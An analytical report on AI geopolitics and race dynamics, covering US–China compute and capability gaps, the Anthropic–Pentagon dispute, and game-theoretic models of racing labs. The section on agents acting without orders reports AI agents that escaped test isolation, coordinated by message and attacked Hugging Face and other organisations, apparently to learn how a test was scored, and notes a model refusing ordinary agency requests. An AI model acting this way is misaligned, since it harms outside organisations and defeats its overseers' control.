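Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to work out where AI chips have gone since 2022. The other two rows below come from Akimitsu.

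| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Computing power of AI chips since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | 41% | 48% |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 33% | about 66% |

The first two rows don't show that China's share fell, since Epoch counted clusters in one and chips in the other. China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11 per cent in gigawatts of electric power, but Chinese chips provide less computing power per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and uses 170 megawatts. That is equivalent to about 480 H100s per megawatt, while Epoch's estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025 imply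 nearly 900.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, whereas the table implies five to seven times. The ratio is hard to estimate partly because some chips are smuggled. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate also excludes foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent, and such renting is generally legal.

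China's lead in the last two rows is real, but it is weak evidence about the most capable models. A count of releases gives a middling model the same weight as the best one. OpenRouter lets software developers switch between many companies' models, so price strongly affects which ones they use there. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) notes that Moonshot sells Kimi K3 for far less than the premium models it competes with. OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

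### Which companies have the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most of it did not go to building or running the best models. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI uses 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working supply, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together use less than half. Google and Meta use much of their computing power to serve cloud customers and to choose which posts and adverts people see.

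OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. If they hold 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power today and their share grows by a third each year, they will hold 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as factories make chips. Epoch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a fairly open field could become a duopoly even if no competitor leaves.

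The companies also rent from one another. Anthropic trains on chips that belong to Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces such ties among several thousand organisations and finds loops in which companies depend on each other. Counting developers as separate poles, like the great powers before 1914, may therefore overstate how independent they are.

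### How long a lead lasts

Epoch combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Counting Claude 3 Opus, 17 models had held the lead since then by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

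Those 17 changes exaggerate how unstable the top is, because Epoch counts any increase, however small, and includes cases where a company overtakes its own model. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 with a score of 150.5 against 150.0, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. OpenAI also overtook its own models with o1-mini and o3-pro, so three of the six longest leads ended without a change of company.

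Every leader on the index since 2023 has been American, so the same race has had both seven-week leads and, between countries, a lead of more than three years.

### How far behind China and open models are

Epoch measures China's lag by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding how long ago the best American model was last at about that level. In May 2026, for example, Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.2. The leading American model had been within a point of that until 11 December 2025, so the lag was a little over five months on the day of release. It then grew by a day each day until the next strong Chinese model came out. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

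Other estimates for 2026 are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, instead describes a performance gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. A small percentage gap is compatible with a lag of months. Qwen3.7-Max scored only 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro, the American leader at the time, but the percentage means very little because the index has no natural zero. On a different index, from Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model in late November 2026 scored 28 per cent below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (47 against 65).

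Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so the lag of open models is largely the same as the lag of Chinese models. Epoch found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Progress had evidently sped up, so each month of lag now meant a larger difference in ability, as in Buterin's example.

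None of these tests measures how well a model performs military tasks. A model that is six months behind at mathematics might be as good as the leader at sorting satellite images, or much worse at breaking into a network.

### What could widen the gaps

AI that speeds up AI research would help whoever has the best AI and enough chips to run it. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader's pace then doubles while the follower's stays the same. After a year, the gap equals 18 months of progress at the old pace. Epoch's method would show a lag of only nine months, because the leader passed the follower's current level nine months earlier.

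This doesn't seem to have opened a large gap yet. The Chinese lag in mid-2026 was close to its average since 2023, so if AI was already speeding up American research, something was helping Chinese developers almost as much. That may change as developers run more AI workers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

American and Chinese supplies of computing power are diverging more clearly. New capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal to about 2 million H100s, roughly matching all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main obstacle is getting fast memory, which export controls block. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in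 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

But an advantage in computing power gives a smaller lead in capability. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage equals two years of growth, yet the measured lead is about half a year. Chinese developers have made up the difference by using chips more efficiently and by learning from American work.

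Export controls can widen or narrow the gap, because Washington keeps changing them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China 3 million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Later in the year, the Commerce Department tightened the rules for Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, postponed releases because of the tighter rules, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. That is a guess based on a few weeks of news, and the Chinese developers' next releases will test it.

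### What closes them

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the fullest estimate of how much followers gain from the leader. It puts China six to seven months behind, but the estimated gap would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American developers. The article compares this to cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind.

Developers can follow the leaders through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can also read published methods, buy the same specialised training material once it is cheaper, or steal secrets or model weights. The evidence on theft is the weakest. DW reported accusations of intellectual property theft after Kimi K3 appeared, but an accusation doesn't show how many months anyone gained. Several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Anthropic described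 stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware says such measures are now affecting DeepSeek. If Chinese companies' progress slows while their chip supply holds steady, that would be fairly good evidence that copying mattered.

A follower can get close to the leader by copying, but copying alone can't put it ahead. So if ChinaTalk's estimate is right, China is less likely to overtake the United States than the short lag suggests. A decisive American lead is also less likely, as long as American companies keep selling access to their best models.

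### Models nobody outside can see

All these rankings cover only models that the public can use. Developers test a model for weeks or months before release, and some never release their strongest. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. It announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. For three weeks before that release, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the public index, although OpenAI already had o3, which scored higher.

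A company's real position is its public position plus the time it holds models back before release. Suppose company A's best public model is two months behind company B's, but A holds its models for six months and B for one. A is then three months ahead. Since public leads last about seven weeks, waiting two months longer than a rival is enough to reverse the order. Nobody outside the companies knows how long each one waits now. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says that developers openly keep stronger models for internal research, which suggests that the wait can be long and varies.

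The same uncertainty is less serious between the two countries, because the public lag is longer. If American developers hold models back for four months before release and Chinese developers for one, a public lag of seven months is really ten. China would be ahead only if one of its developers had secretly held back a model for most of a year, and that developer would have had to build it with a fraction of the chips. But governments can't rule this out, which is part of why supporters of MAIM worry about visibility. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes officials and analysts in Washington who still expect a hidden Chinese advantage although a year of tests has shown China behind. She thinks they mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. A Chinese official could also underestimate the United States by assuming that its best public model is the best it has.

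### One pole, two or several?

For states, "bipolar" fits best, although the poles are very unequal. American and Chinese organisations released 89 per cent of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, so there is no third contender. Although one could call the system unipolar by computing power alone, Wohlforth's argument depends on rivals giving up, and no government that is half a year behind has reason to. The system also differs from the balance Mearsheimer had in mind, because one side has most of the chips and has never lost the lead. It resembles the 1950s more than the 1970s, since there are two main rivals, one is well ahead, and neither is sure by how much.

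AI capability is spread across several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each led Epoch's index at some point since 2024, Meta and xAI are close behind, and several Chinese developers are within a year of the leaders. No American company has a lead close to the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted for the United States.

Both labels could change soon. If China's lag grew past a year and kept growing, "unipolar" would describe the states better. The companies would start to look bipolar if OpenAI and Anthropic took most of the world's computing power, as in Epoch's illustration, even if a dozen others kept releasing models.

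## Whether AI developers are powers in their own right

Whether the AI world has two poles or at least five depends on whether structural theory may count companies as well as states.

### What a company would need

Waltz never drew up a test for companies, but his theory only works for actors with certain properties. A pole needs:

- *Independent means of survival.* It can keep going by its own efforts, without a stronger actor's permission or protection.
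- *Control over its capabilities.* It decides when and how to use its strength, and nobody else can switch that strength off.
- *Unity of action.* It can settle on one policy and carry it out, so that others can treat it as a single player.

A company can come close to being a power in its own right. In the early nineteenth century the English East India Company had an army of about 200,000, taxed millions of Indians, and made war and peace with Indian rulers. But it relied on soldiers and territory, which no AI developer has, and it operated under a charter from Parliament. Parliament ended the company's rule in 1858 after a rebellion.

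### Money, expertise and access

Ian Bremmer made the best-known case for treating technology companies as powers in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that they design digital space, write its rules and police it, so governments have only limited control over it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter blocked a sitting president from his accounts, though no court or law required them to.

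Spending figures support his view. Segal notes that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the government figure excludes military research and reflects what Washington chose to spend, not what it could spend. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so it could match the private investment of 2024 with less than 2 per cent of its budget.

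The gap in expertise would be harder to close, because most of the people who understand the strongest models work for the companies that build them.

Developers also decide who gets a new model first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos, a model particularly good at finding security flaws in software, for cyber defence. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit described below, records that the company briefed senior officials before anyone outside could use Mythos and gave government agencies access later. So for a time, a private company had a powerful cyber capability that its own government lacked.

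In December 2026 people in Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, two cities that Ukraine holds, reported that they could no longer use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні* traces this to Anthropic's list of supported regions, which excludes five Ukrainian regions without distinguishing occupied areas from the rest. The ability to cut off two cities in a country at war is the sort of power Bremmer describes. But Western companies often draw such boundaries to comply with sanctions, so Anthropic may have just applied its government's policy crudely.

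### What the host state holds

A developer's data centres, staff and bank accounts are all on some state's territory. A court can freeze the accounts, police can enter the buildings, and regulators can refuse a connection to the power grid. A company that generates its own electricity still needs permits and fuel. Export controls limit where a developer can send its chips, so it could not easily move abroad, and if it did, it would be under another state's authority.

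Developers seem to do better on unity, since a chief executive can change a company's policy quickly. But OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Governments are often divided too, but their soldiers can't resign together and join another country's army.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

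A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested how far an AI developer can refuse its own government's demands. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

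Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very grave. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a weapon or a computer system within the law. After an early court ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that such control does not belong to "a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, claimed that Anthropic wanted officers to call it in real time if they needed an exception. He also warned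 that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He said that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objected to the uncertainty created if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

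On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

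Anthropic sued over both designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the one based on a law about sabotage by an "adversary", and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also thought it inconsistent to threaten to treat a company as essential to national security and then, days later, call it a danger. Those positions are less contradictory than they sound, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an army that can't do without it. She had stronger evidence in an email Michael sent Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

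In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind it covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the majority did not need to find hostile intent. It held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

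Both courts also considered who controls Claude once the military has it, which bears on the second requirement for a pole. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, or see what anyone asks it. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But the appeals court thought Anthropic could still train its restrictions into a model before handing it over. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that the court relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked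 to fix the problem. A developer therefore seems to have a lot of control over a model while training it and very little after delivering it.

The dispute continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government asked the court in November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans. On 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain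 Risk* (2026). The article also reports that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

The dispute is fairly good evidence that a rich developer can refuse its host government and survive. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most one four-hundredth of what Anthropic raised from investors that November. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's own claim that its lost business is in the billions of dollars. But unlike a state, Anthropic defended itself by suing, and it relied on a judge whose orders the government had to obey. Waltz called such an arrangement hierarchy, the opposite of anarchy.

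The government could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out at the February meeting. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Dropping the only company with a model of that quality would have been much harder. In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that the administration was defending the blacklist while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos. A developer's independence from its host state therefore seems to depend on how far ahead of its domestic rivals it is. If five American companies have similar capabilities, the government can replace any one of them, so having more companies makes each less like a pole.

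Neither side was fully united. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Trump administration did not entirely agree on Anthropic either. Waltz's theory treats states as single actors for simplicity, so it would be unfair to rule companies out because their staff disagree. Companies more clearly fail the the criterion of independent survival.

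### Chinese companies and the Party

Segal thinks the relationship between government and developers is more stable in China, and counts this among the country's advantages. He says the Communist Party is in command. It sets long-term strategy, steers private companies towards it, and speeds the transfer of AI to the army through its policy of *military-civil fusion*. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to help with state intelligence work.

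In 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later, the authorities halted Ant's share sale, which was to raise about $34 billion, two days before trading was due to begin. Amodei also criticised his government's plans, yet Anthropic's share sale went ahead while the Pentagon still considered the company a risk. The comparison is not exact, since Chinese regulators had real worries about Ant's lending, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer winning a ruling like Lin's.

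But the contrast is easy to exaggerate. The US government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help while agencies phased out its products. Segal himself says the interests of the Party and Chinese companies do not always overlap. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that many developers still wanted. Party officials probably also depend on developers to explain what new models can do, much as American officials do.

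Both governments can stop a developer from acting against them, and the Party can do so faster and with less resistance. It therefore seems right to count two poles, not five or more, when considering war between great powers. Developers still affect how strong each pole is and what it can do at short notice.

### Agents that act without orders

Whether we count states or companies as the powers, Waltz's theory assumes that each controls its own capabilities, as a state chooses its missiles' targets. But in 2026, *AI agents* (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into outside systems several times without their developers' authorisation.

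Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

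On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Developers' agents also entered an Australian government portal without authorisation in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after such incidents.

This does not make the agents poles, because they ran on computers that other people owned and paid for. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already function as centres of power, and that we should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this on what AI does, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, and does not claim that AI is conscious. That may be a useful way to think about regulation, but a system can influence a great many loans without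 being able to sustain itself. An agent that could pay for its own computing power and copy itself beyond its developer's reach would be much harder to rule out as a pole.

The incidents still weaken structural theory. Measures of capability overstate a holder's strength if its systems do not reliably follow orders. The appeals court worried that Claude might refuse an order in battle, and a government that relies on AI agents must also worry that they will do things nobody ordered. Deterrence also becomes less direct, because it works on people who decide whether to attack. A threat of retaliation can't stop an attack that no person chose, but it can give developers and governments a reason to contain their agents better.

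Rivals may also mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until a week after it ended. American officials could have truthfully denied ordering an attack on the ministry, but Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe them, especially if China expected the kind of covert sabotage that MAIM involves.

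Each extra developer raises the chance of such a break-in, much as each extra rival raises the chance of a false alarm under MAIM. The number of developers therefore matters even if only their host states count as poles.

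## Does the number of developers change how fast they race?

A new developer adds another set of agents that could break into someone's systems, and it may also make the other developers hurry. Economists and AI researchers have modelled such races since at least 2013, and they mostly agree that competing developers take more risks than they would under a rule that bound them all. They disagree about whether adding a third or a fifth developer makes them take even more.

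### Skill and shortcuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets up a simple model that later writers have often borrowed. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

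A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and shows that without enmity, each firm's expected payoff equals the chance of avoiding disaster, so no firm gains by cutting corners.

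More teams usually mean more danger. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. In return it accepts a higher risk of disaster, but only in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance at

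*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. A team with many rivals will probably lose the race, so it has little to lose by being careless.

When *μ* is high, skill matters a lot and shortcuts matter little. At maximum enmity, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *μ* = 2, two teams | *μ* = 2, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
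|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two only when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Less enmity always lowers the risk. When *μ* is 2 and everyone's capability is public, reducing enmity (*e*) to 0.5 lowers the risk from 42 to 23 per cent with two teams and from 67 to 45 per cent with five.

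Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops some of its precautions to stay ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, doubt that this holds in general, because rivals may also learn that they are far apart and compete less. They find that the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless a small advantage nearly settles who wins.

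### The price of a month's delay

Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn but also leaves dangerous systems in use longer. With Gan's numbers, delay lowers the risk on balance. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, delay would only add danger, and the labs would have no reason to slow down, even together.

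Competing labs go faster than they would choose to as a group, for two reasons. First, a catastrophe would ruin all of them, but each lab counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Second, a head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership, but the industry gains nothing from this because one of the labs will win the prize anyway.

Gan combines the two in a hurdle, which is the cut in hazard that one more month of delay must bring before a racing lab accepts it:

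*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Arriving a month sooner is worth *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* to a lab, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Since a lab receives only 1/*N* of the benefit of its own caution, that benefit has to be *N* times as large to persuade it to wait.

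For three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. With that *κ*, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The hurdle is then about 8.3 per cent a month, of which ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, disregard for the other labs' losses for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, they would accept a month of delay for a cut of only 0.25 per cent.

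| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan's model gives the same 81 per cent for five labs as for four. It reserves 5 per cent of computing power for safety, so four labs are already going as fast as the model allows. The matching figures therefore don't show that a fifth lab would be harmless.

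These inputs are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. We can therefore use the calculation to see how the danger changes when something else does, but not to judge how dangerous a three-lab race is. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, a common rule cuts the risk to about 4 per cent.

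The effect of an extra lab also depends on where the hazard comes from. In the table, a given pace creates the same total hazard with two labs as with five, so each lab contributes less when there are more of them. Gan also tries a version in which the hazard per lab is fixed. The formula for that version gives a hurdle of 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Each lab therefore races no harder with five labs than with two, and research shares can fall as labs are added. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs are running dangerous projects. A fixed hazard per lab seems closer to the break-ins of 2026, which began in separate systems at separate companies.

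If every lab in a three-lab race devotes 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster. Under a common rule, the same share leaves a risk of 4 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 covers controls and audits but not speed, so it does not change the hurdle in this model.

One lab slowing down alone also achieves fairly little. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how many labs there are. If one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps no matter who wins. With two labs, any prize is large enough, but the prize must be worth more than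 three times that amount with three labs and more than eight times with four.

In Gan's model, the race would disappear if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would speed up all of them equally, and each would weigh the added danger against the time saved just as a common rule does. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. A lab that published four months late would keep a four-month head start, which would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.35. The model also omits foreign rivals, as well as terrorists who might read the findings.

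*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard in a race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

### Can extra rivals make developers more careful?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that two competitors are the worst case and adding more reduces recklessness. In his model, each developer chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI. Loosening them makes the AI stronger, but past some unknown point the AI destroys everyone, and the least restricted system determines the risk for all.

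Let *v* be the value of winning, compared with a loss of 1 from a catastrophe. The pressure to loosen restrictions is then proportional to

(*N* − 1)*v*/(*N*(*N* + *v*)).

If winning is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the pressure is about a third lower with five developers than with two. But the result depends on *v* being small. By the same formula, three developers are worse than two once *v* is above 1.

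Polborn disagrees with Armstrong and his co-authors because he makes different assumptions about what a shortcut does. In their simplest case, a small shortcut improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, and the team's carelessness does harm only if it wins. Polborn assumes that a shortcut is less likely to change the winner when there are more teams, and that a careless loser can also cause the catastrophe. The first assumption is harder to judge, but the second looks right for AI, since a system can escape its developer's control without being the market leader.

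In Polborn's model, all developers end up with the same restrictions, which depend only on the developer that values winning most. A careful developer gains nothing by being stricter than the least strict one, because the danger exists anyway. A more crowded field is therefore safer only if the newcomers are no more reckless than the developers already in it. If one developer in ten would take almost any risk to win, the chance that the field includes at least one such developer is 19 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with five.

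In a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (This is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce, who studied alliance blocs.) In their model, if more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

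Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though each would expect to be worse off by reaching human-level AI. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This closely resembles Tan's suicide region, except that here the number of firms helps determine whether they are in it.

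More resources per firm always bring human-level AI sooner. They also increase the risk if the number of firms is above the same critical number, but reduce it if the number is below, because firms then spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few developers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among firms, roughly as breaking up Google would. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, which is closer to a Chinese developer arriving with its own chips. In both models, the race becomes more dangerous as firms are added, at least in the cases Gan calculated. Because the models make different assumptions about resources, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

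### When two firms pace themselves

In the models so far, developers choose a pace or a level of safety once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and react to each other. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's AI stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The model assumes that the firms care only about these profits and not about the public.

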